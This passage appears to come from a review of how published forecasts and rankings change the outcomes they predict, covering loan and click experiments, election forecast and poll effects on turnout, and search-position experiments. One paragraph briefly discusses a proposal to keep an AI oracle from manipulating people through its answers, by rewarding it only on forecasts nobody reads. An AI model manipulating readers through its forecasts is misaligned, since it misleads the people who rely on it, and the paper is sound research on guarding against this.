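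Gower-Winter and Krempl also compared their test with an earlier method, which checks whether a model gets better or worse at identifying positive cases after people start using it. The earlier method gave less consistent results, even with ten times as many cases. It did especially badly with accurate models, because in these simulations only wrong predictions changed outcomes, and an accurate model makes few of them. The comparison may be a little unfair, since they couldn't obtain the original code and rebuilt the method from a written description.

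### A test on real clicks

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset collected to study this kind of influence, so they used one from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes a seven-day experiment in November 2019 in which the shop chose some of its recommendations entirely at random. Each visitor saw three items side by side. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and ignored the items in the centre.

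Position affected clicks on men's items (p = 0.014; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.4 per cent of the time). No effect was detected for women's items (p = 0.87). These labels describe the clothes, so the result does not show that male and female shoppers behave differently. Nor does it show that position matters more for men's items than for women's, which would require a test of the difference between the two effects.

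They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size from the men's data to see how often a smaller experiment would have found the effect. The test detected it 52 per cent of the time at the largest size, 100,000, and only 9 per cent of the time at 10,000. The correlation between position and clicks was 0.004, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. By the formula, an effect this small needs about 120,000 cases per group to reach the threshold, so a detection rate of about half at 100,000 is close to expected.

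Clicks were also rare, at about one for every 200 items shown. When Gower-Winter and Krempl discarded most of the non-clicks to make the two outcomes equally common, the detection rate at a sample size of 1,000 rose from 5 to 23 per cent. Discarding non-clicks reduces the data to analyse but not the size of the experiment, because the shop still has to show visitors about 100,000 randomly chosen items to collect 500 clicks.

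The case study shows that the test can find a tiny effect in real data, but an item's position on a page is only loosely comparable to a forecast, because ZOZOTOWN's users were not shown a probability that they could believe or doubt. The two are related because recommender systems put the items they predict people will like in prominent places, and experiments on search engines use the same connection between prediction and position.

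### When predictions change who turns up

Predictions can also change which cases arrive in future. If a lender approves people with a certain income, more people like them may apply. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this. The lender would divide applicants into income bands and label alternate bands "will repay" and "will default", whatever it really believed. It would swap the labels every 1,000 applications.

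Within each period, the researchers compare the first 100 cases with the last 100. If approving good borrowers attracts more of them, the share of correct "will repay" labels will grow during the period. The researchers then test statistically whether the shares of correct and incorrect labels changed differently over many periods. A recession might also change who applies, but it is unlikely to follow the timetable of the swaps.

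All the evidence comes from simulations, most of them with self-fulfilling influence. In a smaller set with self-defeating influence, the test detected the two strongest levels in 100 and 94 per cent of runs, a weaker level in half, and the weakest in 4 per cent. It also falsely reported influence in 10 per cent of runs with none, which is more often than it detected the weakest level.

Across all the simulations, the false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe this as low, but they had set the threshold at 1 per cent. Even allowing for their testing two labels and repeating each simulation only 50 times, 20 per cent is far too high. Before relying on a test like this, researchers should try it on *placebo questions*, whose outcomes no reader of the forecast could affect, such as how much rain will fall tomorrow. If the test repeatedly shows an influence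 on these outcomes, researchers should put little trust in its other results.

The researchers also added artificial influence to real datasets. The test worked almost perfectly on loan and water quality data except when the influence was very weak, but it failed completely on credit card data, where only 0.172 per cent of cases were fraud. The test works best before a predictive model is in use. When an ordinary model handled a quarter of the simulated cases, detection fell noticeably because the model had already pushed the population towards a stable state in which little more would change.

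Conventional monitoring for rising errors detected nothing in these simulations, because self-fulfilling influence can reduce a model's errors. The alternating test avoids that weakness, but the lender has to make mistakes on purpose, including approving people it expects to default.

### What existing records can show

Using existing records would cost less than running a new experiment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines a method in which an analyst trains a second model on the facts about each case, the prediction issued and the eventual outcome. If the second model learns the right relationship, the analyst can get the response curve by changing the prediction, keeping the facts the same and seeing what the outcome would have been.

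They prove that the method cannot work in general if the original model always makes the same prediction from the same facts. The records then contain only one prediction for each kind of case, so an apparent effect of the prediction could equally be an effect of the facts. In a simulation based on American census data, the second model wrongly attributed the outcome entirely to the prediction. Under a new set of predictions, it performed worse than a model trained without the old ones.

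Random noise in the predictions makes the method possible. Some organisations add noise to the figures they release to protect people's privacy, so two people with identical records may receive different predictions. In the simulations, even a little noise was enough when the second model had 200,000 cases to learn from. If the range of noise is limited, though, the records can only show the effects of predictions close to those the original model would have made without noise.

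A cut-off can also help measure a forecast's effect. In the school counsellors example, students with forecasts of 49 and 51 per cent are much alike, so comparing them shows the effect of falling below the cut-off. It doesn't show the effect on a student at 10 per cent unless the analyst assumes that the extra attention helps everyone equally.

The remaining possibility depends on the original model being more complicated than reality. Suppose repayment rises with income in a straight line, but the lender's predictions follow a curve. If actual repayments show the same curve, it must have come from the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this is enough to identify the predictions' effect, provided that this effect adds to the effects of the other facts. In practice this is the hardest of the conditions to trust, because nobody can confirm from the records that the relationship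 would have been a straight line without the predictions.

These methods need a full record of the facts behind each prediction. That may be realistic for a credit score with 20 inputs, but it is much harder for an AI forecaster that reads 212 sources before answering. However, a chatbot's answers to the same question vary partly at random, so a company that logged them could compare users who happened to receive different forecasts about their own exams or job applications. The logs would be of little use for measuring influence on an election, because every answer concerns the same event.

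### One event and many readers

An election happens once, under a single set of published forecasts, so no one can observe how it would have turned out under different ones. An experimenter can instead pool many questions and randomise the forecast on each. This measures the average influence across all the questions, which may be very different from the influence on any one of them. It also requires many questions, with the table giving a total of 780 even for the fairly steep curve used above and forecasts 20 points apart.

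The alternative is to randomise which readers see which forecast and measure what each reader does. This provides thousands of cases from a single event, but the forecast's effect on the event may not be the sum of its effects on individual readers. If one depositor in a hundred sees a forecast that a bank will fail, those few may withdraw their savings without endangering the bank. If every depositor sees it, the queue to withdraw money will alarm people who didn't believe the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that when people affect one another, changing one person's prediction differs from introducing a new model for everybody.

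Readers also pass forecasts on. If someone who sees a gloomy forecast tells a neighbour in the comparison group, the two groups will behave more alike and the experiment will underestimate the forecast's influence. Randomising whole towns instead of individuals reduces this problem but leaves far fewer units to randomise.

Slow outcomes also make testing difficult. A lender that randomises predictions about five-year loans must wait five years or analyse only the loans whose outcomes it already knows, among which early defaults will be overrepresented. If a bad forecast only brings forward defaults that would have happened anyway, a lender that analyses the results early will mistake a change in timing for a change in the final outcome.

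### Randomising without false forecasts

When genuine forecasts disagree, economists have randomised which one each person sees. This is less troubling than randomising the prediction itself. A doctor cannot ethically tell patients at random that they are dying, and lending rules can prevent a bank from assigning interest rates by lottery.

Roth and Wohlfart (2018), in *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, randomised which forecast they showed to Americans in full-time work. In the summer of 2017, some participants saw a professional forecaster's estimate of a 35 per cent chance that the economy would shrink in the last quarter of the year. Others saw a different professional's estimate of 5 per cent. On average, participants moved about one-third of the way from their earlier opinion to the forecast they saw. Those who became more pessimistic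 planned to spend less.

Roth and Wohlfart explain that they compared two forecasts, instead of one forecast with none, because receiving any forecast can make people more certain, draw their attention to its source or make them feel that they were wrong. When everyone receives a forecast, these side effects should be similar in both groups, so the remaining difference comes from the number forecast. The design measures the response to a change in the forecast and leaves out the effect of publishing a forecast at all.

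Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2020), in *Betting on the House*, measured real decisions on a much larger scale. In June 2019 they sent letters to 57,910 Americans trying to sell their homes. A fifth of the letters gave only the current median price of similar homes nearby. The others added one of five genuine figures, chosen at random: the price change over the past year, the average annual change over the past two years, or a forecast for the next year from one of three statistical models. For two-bedroom homes in one Florida postcode, these figures ranged from 1.2 to 4.1 per cent a year.

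Sellers who expect prices to rise have a reason to hold out for a better offer, and these sellers did. Each additional percentage point in the figure reduced the chance of a sale within 12 weeks by 0.35 percentage points. The effect was still 0.295 points after 28 weeks, so it was more than a brief delay. As a check, Bottan and Perez-Truglia looked for effects on things the letters couldn't have changed, such as the original asking price, and found none.

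Many people never read their letter or only partly believed it. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that raising a seller's own expectation by one point reduces the chance of a sale by 2.63 points, about 7.5 times the effect of the letter. The required sample shrinks with the square of the effect size, so an experiment in which everyone read and fully believed the figure would have needed roughly a fiftieth as many people.

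This is strong evidence that forecasts change what people do, but the forecasts were about prices and the outcome was whether a home sold. Letters to a sample of sellers can't show whether prices would rise if every seller in a city saw an optimistic forecast and held out for more. *Home Price Expectations and Spending* (Chopra, Roth and Wohlfart, 2025) also measured behaviour rather than prices. It randomised expert forecasts of house prices and found that renters spent less when they expected higher prices, while homeowners' spending barely changed.

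### Withholding a forecast

When no second genuine forecast is available, a forecaster can publish its real forecast on some questions, chosen at random, and stay silent on the rest. Nobody receives a false number, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups shows the effect of publishing. Forecasting platforms that keep forecasts sealed for a time allow a similar comparison. Withholding a forecast can do harm, since staying silent about a hurricane could kill people, but it is usually easier to defend than making one up.

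The experiment is also less efficient if the forecaster withholds only a few forecasts. Withholding one in ten requires about 2.8 times as many questions in total as withholding half, for the same chance of detecting an effect. The published forecasts also still differ from question to question for good reasons, so the experiment cannot show how the outcome would change if the forecaster published a different number.

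*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed random withholding for another purpose, to stop an AI from manipulating people through its answers. The AI is rewarded for accuracy only when nobody reads its forecast, so it learns to predict what would happen if the forecast went unread. In the paper's simulation, a company that would make a profit of 6 without a published forecast makes 7.8 after the AI publishes a forecast of 6.

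*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that such a forecast describes the wrong world, because people who read it are no longer in the situation it assumes. The paper instead asks for forecasts that remain correct after people have read them. The objection matters to anyone who wants to know what will happen, but a researcher measuring influence needs the first kind of forecast as a baseline. In the simulation, the gap of 1.8 between that forecast and the actual profit is the influence of publishing it.

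Armstrong and O'Rourke add that when a forecast is withheld, nobody should ask a second AI the same question, since its answer could influence the outcome instead. That condition is hard to meet now that competing systems give similar answers to the same question. If one company withholds a forecast of 7 per cent while its rival publishes 8.8 per cent, the experiment measures only the additional influence of the first company's forecast. The influence of AI forecasts as a whole could be much larger.

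## Experiments and natural experiments on voters

An election forecast can affect whether people vote and whom they vote for. A change in turnout alters the result only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose candidate A would beat candidate B by 505,000 votes to 495,000 if nobody published a forecast. If a forecast keeps 2 per cent of each side's voters at home, A still wins with 50.5 per cent of the vote. If it keeps 2 per cent of A's voters at home and none of B's, A gets 494,900 votes and loses.

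Political scientists call a gain for the expected winner a *bandwagon effect*, which makes a forecast self-fulfilling, and a gain for the expected loser an *underdog effect*, which makes it self-defeating. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) points out that a bandwagon effect can arise because people switch to the leader or because the leader's existing supporters become keener to vote. Either raises the leader's share of the vote, so election results alone can't show which happened.

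With three or more candidates, strategic voting can produce the same pattern. A voter whose favourite has no chance may switch to the leader to keep out the candidate in second place, without caring about being on the winning side. Researchers can rule this out only when there are two candidates.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) starts from a 1968 formula in which a person votes if P × B + D > C. P is the voter's perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost of voting, such as an hour in a queue. A forecast of an easy win lowers P, which can keep people at home. A strictly rational voter would hardly react, because the true value of P is close to zero in a large electorate, but people tend to overestimate the chance of rare and striking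 events.

The same forecast can make a race look close or settled, depending on whether the forecaster reports the expected vote share or the chance of winning. If a candidate is expected to get 52 per cent of the vote, with a standard error of two points, the candidate has about an 84 per cent chance of winning. Many readers will see 52 per cent as a close race and 84 per cent as a foregone conclusion.

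Westwood and colleagues tested this in a survey of 4,151 Americans. Participants read about an invented Senate race between a candidate who shared their views and one who did not. Each participant saw a forecast, attributed to "a prominent group of statisticians", that gave the first candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning or both, chosen at random. The vote shares ranged from 45 to 55 per cent, and the matching chances of winning from 13 to 87 per cent.

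Participants who saw a forecast vote share of 55 per cent expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote on average. Those who saw an 87 per cent chance of winning expected 64.6 per cent, which would be a landslide. Across all the forecasts, people who saw a chance of winning were also more certain about who would win, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Some people confused the two numbers. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 per cent gave roughly that figure as the vote share they expected.

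About 93 per cent of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Since they gave up nothing by saying so, Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams for five rounds. In each round, a player could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning, both of which the researchers had drawn at random.

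Players voted less when the forecast was lopsided. Compared with a forecast 50 per cent chance of winning, a chance 20 points higher or lower reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points higher or lower reduced it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). A decisive vote was worth $4, so a player interested only in money should have voted only if the vote had more than a 25 per cent chance of being decisive. Players don't seem to have made this calculation. In a follow-up game, telling them that their group had about 32 members or about 512 made no detectable difference.

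The expected vote share had no detectable effect either, but this was a weaker test because vote shares were never more than 10 points from 50 per cent, while chances of winning could be more than 40 points away. The estimated effects per point were similar. Voting fell by 0.17 points for each point of win probability and by 0.13 for each point of vote share, although the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The game suggests that people react more to a small lead in votes when it is expressed as a large lead in probability, but it doesn't show that they ignore vote shares.

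The game also produced no sign that favourites and underdogs reacted differently. If real voters behaved like this, a lopsided forecast would reduce both sides' votes at a similar rate and would rarely change the winner. The argument that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 therefore needs other evidence. Westwood and colleagues point out that win probabilities increased certainty most when the participant's own candidate was ahead, and that the websites publishing such forecasts in 2016 had left-leaning audiences. Both facts make a larger effect on Clinton's side plausible, but neither is a measurement of turnout.

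### What the critics objected to

The election forecasting website FiveThirtyEight criticised an early version of the paper on its podcast, and Messing, one of the paper's authors, replied in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*. The hosts observed that participants underestimated the favourite's chances whichever kind of forecast they saw. People told that their candidate had an 87 per cent chance of winning estimated it at 70 per cent on average, while people shown the matching vote share estimated it at 60 per cent. Win probabilities thus gave people a slightly more accurate idea of who would win.

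Messing agrees, but replies that the paper is about confusion and that confused people can still end up closer to the truth. Accuracy matters less for measuring influence than either side suggests, because a correct belief that the race is decided can stop someone from voting as easily as a mistaken one.

The hosts also asked how 55 per cent of the vote, with a margin of error of two points, could match an 87 per cent chance of winning. Messing calculated the margin of error from the average of 20 polls, but the chance of winning from the spread of individual polls, which is about 4.5 points. If the two-point margin covered all the uncertainty, the candidate would be practically certain to win, so the two formats were not strictly equivalent. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the result, since showing the margin of error made no difference to people's answers and a matching probability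 would have been even further from 50 per cent.

Other critics object to win probabilities in general. Messing quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari, who concluded after 2016 that forecasters should express uncertainty with an estimated vote share and a margin of error. Messing also concedes that the experiments leave out the headlines and commentary that surround real forecasts, and that they cannot show whether forecasts were decisive in 2016.

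### Field experiments in real elections

Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, tested whether polls affect real turnout. During the 2010 elections for state governors, they asked voters how close they expected the race to be, showed them a poll that indicated either a close race or a clear lead, and asked again. People moved their beliefs towards the poll they saw, but these beliefs had no detectable effect on whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between the polls people received and turnout.

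This result is compatible with the game's, because Gerber and colleagues showed people polls, and vote shares had no detectable effect in the game either. Neither study tested whether a win probability keeps real voters at home. Real voters have habits and a sense of duty that players in a five-round game lack, and they hear about the race from many other sources.

The polls may also have changed beliefs too little. Even after seeing them, people overestimated the probability of a very close election, so many may still have thought their vote could matter. Westwood and colleagues add that experiments using postcards have found no effect, and that researchers cannot check whether anyone read the cards. The letters to home sellers raised the same problem. Gerber and colleagues warn that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much their treatments changed beliefs.

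Field experiments also need large samples, because detecting a one-point change in turnout can take tens of thousands of people in each group. A change that small on one side can decide a close election, so an experiment that finds no effect may have missed one that matters.

A large telephone experiment in seven states, reported by Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, had a different result. Some people heard that few votes had decided a class of contests, and others heard that many had. The first message raised turnout more than the second, and also more than a standard reminder to vote. The researchers described a class of contests to avoid giving people new information about the candidates in their own race, as a poll might. People can evidently respond to closeness, but a call urging them to think about it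 is a stronger prompt than a number on a website.

### Voting after the result is known

The estimate from a French reform is much larger. Before 2005, all of France voted in presidential elections on a Sunday. French Polynesia and the territories in and near the Americas are many hours behind Paris, so their polling stations were still open when television channels announced the result. Voters in French Polynesia could hear it at nine in the morning. The announcements were based on exit polls and early counts, and were typically within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final share. The reform moved voting in these territories to Saturday so that residents would vote without knowing how the mainland had voted.

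Morton and colleagues compared the western territories with French territories further east, whose residents had always voted before the announcement. Between 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose 19 points in the western territories, from 46 to 65 per cent, and 9 points in the eastern ones, from 55 to 64 per cent. The eastern rise was not caused by the reform. The difference between the two rises is 10 points, or about 11 before rounding, and Morton and colleagues conclude that knowing the result had reduced turnout by this much. Other versions of the calculation, using more elections and different assumptions about trends, give reductions of 6 to 18 points.

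Saturday may simply be a more convenient day to vote. To check for this and other changes, Morton and colleagues repeated the calculation for parliamentary elections, in which each territory chooses its own representatives, so the mainland result does not decide the local race. They found no significant change. This check works like a placebo question, but it is rather imprecise. Its main estimate was a rise of 4 points with a standard error of 5, so it could have missed a sizeable effect.

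French law bans exit polls until voting ends, but Belgian and Swiss news sites publish them earlier and attract many French readers. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout by time of day across both rounds and with earlier elections. It finds that turnout fell by about 3 to 4 points after the sites published exit polls during the second round.

American evidence is less clear. In 1980, the television network NBC declared Ronald Reagan president at 8.15 p.m. Eastern time, while people in western states were still voting. According to Westwood and colleagues, research on such early calls generally shows small but meaningful falls in turnout. Morton and colleagues call the same research mixed and note that critics consider some of its survey data unreliable.

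All of these announcements were close to certain, and most of the votes had already been cast when voters saw them. An AI forecast published a week before an election gives people much less reason to think that their own vote is useless, even if it gives one candidate a 90 per cent chance. The French estimates are better treated as the extreme end of the response curve than as a guide to ordinary forecasts.

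### Polls before Swiss referendums

Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, studied polls published while the results of Swiss national referendums were still open, using daily counts of postal votes in the canton of Geneva. When a poll showed a closer race, turnout rose sharply immediately after its release. Before the release, turnout in referendums with closer polls had not differed in level or trend from turnout in other referendums.

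The timing helps to separate the poll's effect from that of a common cause. A controversial proposal might both divide the country evenly and bring out more voters, but it is unlikely to make people start caring more on the very day a pollster publishes its results. As further checks, an earlier version of the research, *Polls, the Press, and Political Participation* (2017), found that closer referendums had higher turnout only when polls existed, and that close polls raised turnout more in cantons where newspapers reported on them more.

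According to the published version (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2024), the extra voters leaned towards the underdog, so close polls increased the underdog's share of the vote. They estimate that the effects were large enough to reverse important referendums under plausible scenarios. This is the most direct evidence here that a poll can change a result, and it suggests that the influence is self-defeating.

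### Do voters join the winning side?

Morton and colleagues found the opposite, a bandwagon effect, in the French territories. Before the reform, each extra point of the leading candidate's margin elsewhere in France was associated with about 1.2 extra points in the western territories. After the reform, it was associated with about 4 points fewer. They interpret the change as evidence that people had been following the announced winner.

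This result is much weaker than the turnout result. The estimate after the reform comes from only two elections with two rounds each. The conservative Nicolas Sarkozy led by about 5 or 6 points in 2007, and the socialist François Hollande led by about 1 to 3 in 2012. If the western territories simply preferred the left, they would have given Hollande a larger local lead despite his smaller national one, which is the pattern Morton and colleagues found. They also can't tell from their data whether people switched sides or the leader's supporters became more likely to vote.

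Morton and colleagues describe similar evidence from California's 2008 presidential primary, in which some small precincts had to vote entirely by post. Barack Obama, the front-runner when California voted, did worse in these precincts than in ones where people could wait until election day, while candidates who had already withdrawn did better. Late voters had seen more news about who was winning, which may have created a bandwagon, but they could also vote strategically, since they knew that a vote for someone who had withdrawn would be wasted.

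Laboratory elections have not settled whether voters follow the majority. In one set of experiments, people joined the majority when the researchers paid them for conforming. In another, later voters abstained more often after learning how earlier people had voted, but did not tend to follow the leader or support the underdog.

The Swiss and French findings could both be right. The losing side learns from a close poll that it can still win, but learns from an announced result that it can't. The direction of influence may therefore depend on the forecast. In that case the response curve is not a straight line, and opposite effects could cancel out in an average across many forecasts.

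### A live forecasting website

In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues studied forecasts in a setting closer to the way people now encounter them. They built a working forecasting website for the 2022 governors' elections and recruited 1,327 people from 15 states. Of these, 1,020 viewed a forecast for their own state before the vote, and 884 returned afterwards. The final forecasts were right about the winner in 32 of 33 states, so the researchers could study realistic forecasts without inventing numbers.

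The researchers randomised only how the forecast was displayed. Some participants saw each candidate's likely range of votes as a shaded band, and others saw a hundred possible results as dots, either in one group or separately for each candidate. A fourth version showed animated balls dropping through a board of pegs. In one comparison, the bands raised the stated intention to vote by 0.78 points on a seven-point scale relative to the single group of dots (95 per cent interval 0.31 to 1.30). This was one of many comparisons, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but it suggests that a forecast's influence can depend on how it is presented as well as on the number.

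The experiment can't show how publishing a forecast compares with publishing none, because every participant saw one and Yang and colleagues first asked about voting intentions afterwards. They also relied on self-reports. In the final survey, 77 per cent of participants reported voting, compared with national turnout of about 46 per cent, so the sample was unusually active and its turnout had little room to rise.

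The written comments suggest why an overall effect might be small. In 29 per cent of the 1,059 responses before the election, people said that they would vote regardless or that other things would decide it. Among the rest, people wrote in 100 responses that seeing one's candidate ahead could discourage voting, and in 92 that seeing one's candidate behind could encourage it. Both effects would make a forecast self-defeating. In another 74 they wrote that being ahead could encourage voting, and in 61 that being behind could discourage it, which would make a forecast self-fulfilling. If people behave as they wrote, much of the influence would cancel out.

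Such comments are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In a preliminary survey of people who had visited forecasting websites, 63 per cent of those who had voted before thought that forecasts affected other people's decisions to vote, but few thought that forecasts affected their own, and these answers can't all be correct.

### Readers who are not ordinary voters

A forecast can also affect an election through a few influential readers. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that the Obama administration's confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to its muted response to Russian interference in 2016. Shortly before the election, James Comey, then FBI director, sent Congress a letter about reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later said he had been certain she would win. Nobody knows what the administration or Comey would have done under a different forecast. An experiment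 on thousands of voters would not detect this kind of influence.

An error in 2018 suggests that traders pay attention to forecasts too. On the night of that year's congressional elections, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial vote counts briefly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives at 60 per cent. The price of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50 per cent, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Little else was happening that could have moved bonds, but traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them independently of the forecast.

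### Which effects could change a result

The table gives the main results. The outcomes differ, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | What people saw | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues, survey | An 87% chance of winning instead of a 55% vote share | Expected vote share | 8 points higher |
| Westwood and colleagues, game | A chance of winning 20 points from even | Paying to vote | 3.4 points lower |
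| Gerber and colleagues | A poll showing a close race or a clear lead | Turnout | None detected |
| Biggers and colleagues | A call describing a class of contests as close | Turnout | Higher, by more than a reminder achieved |
| Morton and colleagues | The result on the French mainland | Turnout | About 11 points lower |
| Morton and colleagues | The result on the French mainland | Vote choice | Towards the winner, on weak evidence |
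| *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* | Exit polls on foreign websites | Turnout | 3 to 4 points lower |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | A closer poll before a Swiss referendum | Turnout and vote choice | Higher turnout and a gain for the underdog |
| Yang and colleagues | The same forecast drawn in different ways | Stated intention to vote | Up to 0.78 points on a seven-point scale |

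The largest fall in turnout probably never changed who won, because the western French territories have only about 1.5 per cent of the country's voters. The likeliest exception was the first round in 2002, when Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly finished second and reached the run-off. Outside these territories, he finished about 254,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Lionel Jospin. The territories had 756,000 registered voters, so an extra 11 percentage points of turnout would have added about 83,000 votes, too few to close that gap even if all had gone to Jospin.

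Much smaller effects could matter in a close race. In 2016, Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and winning all three would have made her president. Wisconsin, the hardest of the three, required about 1.6 per cent more votes for her with no change for Donald Trump. If six in ten of her supporters there voted, their turnout needed to be about one point higher. The game's effect of 3.4 points would be more than enough if it applied only to her supporters, but far from enough if it applied equally to both sides.

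AI forecasters usually answer in probabilities, the format that influenced people most in Westwood and colleagues' experiments. None of the studies in the table told people that a forecast came from an AI, which might make them trust it more or less. To estimate an AI forecast's influence on an election result, a researcher would need to measure the change in turnout and vote choice separately for each candidate's supporters.

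## Experiments on search engines and recommender systems

Search engines and video sites produce outcomes all day, while anyone studying elections may have to wait years for the next one. Each outcome on these sites follows a forecast that the operator's software made a moment earlier.

A recommender system publishes its forecasts in the form of a ranking. Hardt and colleagues describe how a video site might use a model to estimate how well each video suits a particular viewer, then apply a fixed rule that puts the highest-scoring video in the most visible slot. The viewer sees the order but not the scores, and the video's prominent position helps the prediction come true.

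Under the fixed rule, viewers respond to the scores in jumps. Suppose two videos score 0.81 and 0.80. Raising the second score to 0.82 swaps them and may change what many people watch, but lowering it to 0.40 changes nothing if no third video overtakes it. Hardt and colleagues use these jumps to put a lower bound on performative power, the largest average change an operator could cause. The operator could swap everyone's top two items by adjusting the scores, so its power over clicks is at least the average effect of that swap.

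*Position Effects in Search Advertising and Their Moderators* (Narayanan and Kalyanam, 2015) compares advertisements that narrowly won the top slot on a search page with ones that narrowly missed it. The top slot brought 48 more clicks per 10,000 appearances, a gain of 21 per cent over the second slot's average of about 233. Using this figure to bound a search engine's influence on clicks assumes that the advertisements one person sees don't affect what another person clicks, which seems reasonable for private searches.

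### Powermeter

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect of position in ordinary search results without help from the search engines. They built a Chrome extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, Powermeter hid the page, chose an arrangement at random, moved or hid the relevant items, and revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Participants who repeated a search got the same arrangement.

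On Google, Powermeter could leave the page unchanged or swap any two of the first three results. It could also hide the shopping boxes, which are panels of products beside or above the results, either alone or together with the advertisements at the top of the page. Another arrangement hid both and swapped the first two results. On Bing, which few participants used, the only change it made was to swap the first two results.

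The researchers recruited 85 people they trusted and collected clicks from about 57,000 searches between September 2023 and January 2024. They discarded each person's first four days, when knowing about the study might have affected their behaviour, and any clicks for which Powermeter couldn't reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks. To protect participants' privacy, they recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited.

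Their measure is the *performativity gap*, the change in how often people click a result when the search engine uses a different arrangement:

δᵢ(a′) = P(click on result i under a′) − P(click on result i under a₀)

Here a₀ is the search engine's own arrangement, a′ is the alternative, and P is the probability averaged over all searches. The number i refers to the same result wherever it appears on the page. Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when it moved down one place, so the gap was −0.19. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the size of the gap for the top result is a lower bound on the search engine's performative power over clicks on it.

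The table gives each loss as a percentage of the clicks the result would otherwise have received. The paper gives the loss in the first row as 42 per cent in its introduction and 44 per cent in its detailed results.

| Change to the page | Searches included | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Top result moves down one place | All Google searches | 44% |
| Top result moves down two places | All Google searches | 63% |
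| Second result moves down one place | All Google searches | 39% |
| Top result moves down one place | All Bing searches | 53% |
| Shopping box appears | Google searches with a shopping box | Top result loses 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box appear | Google searches with a shopping box | Top result loses 44% |
| Top result moves down one place and shopping box appears | Google searches with a shopping box | 53% |
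| Top result moves down one place, and advertisements and shopping box appear | Google searches with a shopping box | 66% |

Powermeter never added anything to a page, so the last four rows compare pages where it hid these items with pages where it left them visible. Only 3.2 per cent of the clicks came from searches with a shopping box. If Powermeter used its seven arrangements equally often, each had about 200 such clicks, which makes the 66 per cent figure much less certain than the 44 per cent one. The Bing figure is also uncertain because it comes from about 600 searches.

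The main result is hard to attribute to chance. By the formula for an A/B test, a difference between 43 and 24 per cent needs only about 50 cases per group to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect of left and right positions at the online shop ZOZOTOWN needed about 120,000, so placement can matter a lot on one page and very little on another. The 85 participants were not a representative sample of search users, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

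The percentages for search results and advertisements use different baselines. Moving Google's top result from second place back to first would raise its clicks from 24 to 43 per cent, a gain of about 79 per cent, which is the figure to compare with the 21 per cent gain for advertisements.

### Whether one search affects the next

The analysis assumes that the arrangement a person sees in one search doesn't affect what they click in another. This assumption would fail if people who saw a few poor pages learned to distrust the top result and scroll further down. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's investigation of Google, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small to avoid this, and people who tried an early version gave no sign of noticing them.

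Small, occasional changes make the assumption plausible, but they also limit what the results show. Participants kept clicking the top result partly because it was usually good. If Google permanently put its second-best result first, some users might learn to look further down the page or switch to another search engine. Powermeter measured how people respond while they still trust the ranking, so the long-run effect could be smaller.

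The effect of position was larger for searches with more possible results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that these searches produce several results of similar quality, so users have less reason to look past the first. They caution that this comparison isn't causal, because searches with many results may differ in other ways.

### Changing the number instead of the position

Moving a result up or down a list changes both how easy it is to reach and how good people expect it to be. A published probability has no position on a list, so experiments that alter a predicted rating are more like publishing an AI forecast.

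Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had already rated. With no prediction on the screen, people mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the researchers displayed a "prediction" one point above or below the earlier rating, the new ratings tended to move in the same direction. However, participants were recalling films they had seen some time before, and an uncertain memory may be easier to influence than a fresh opinion.

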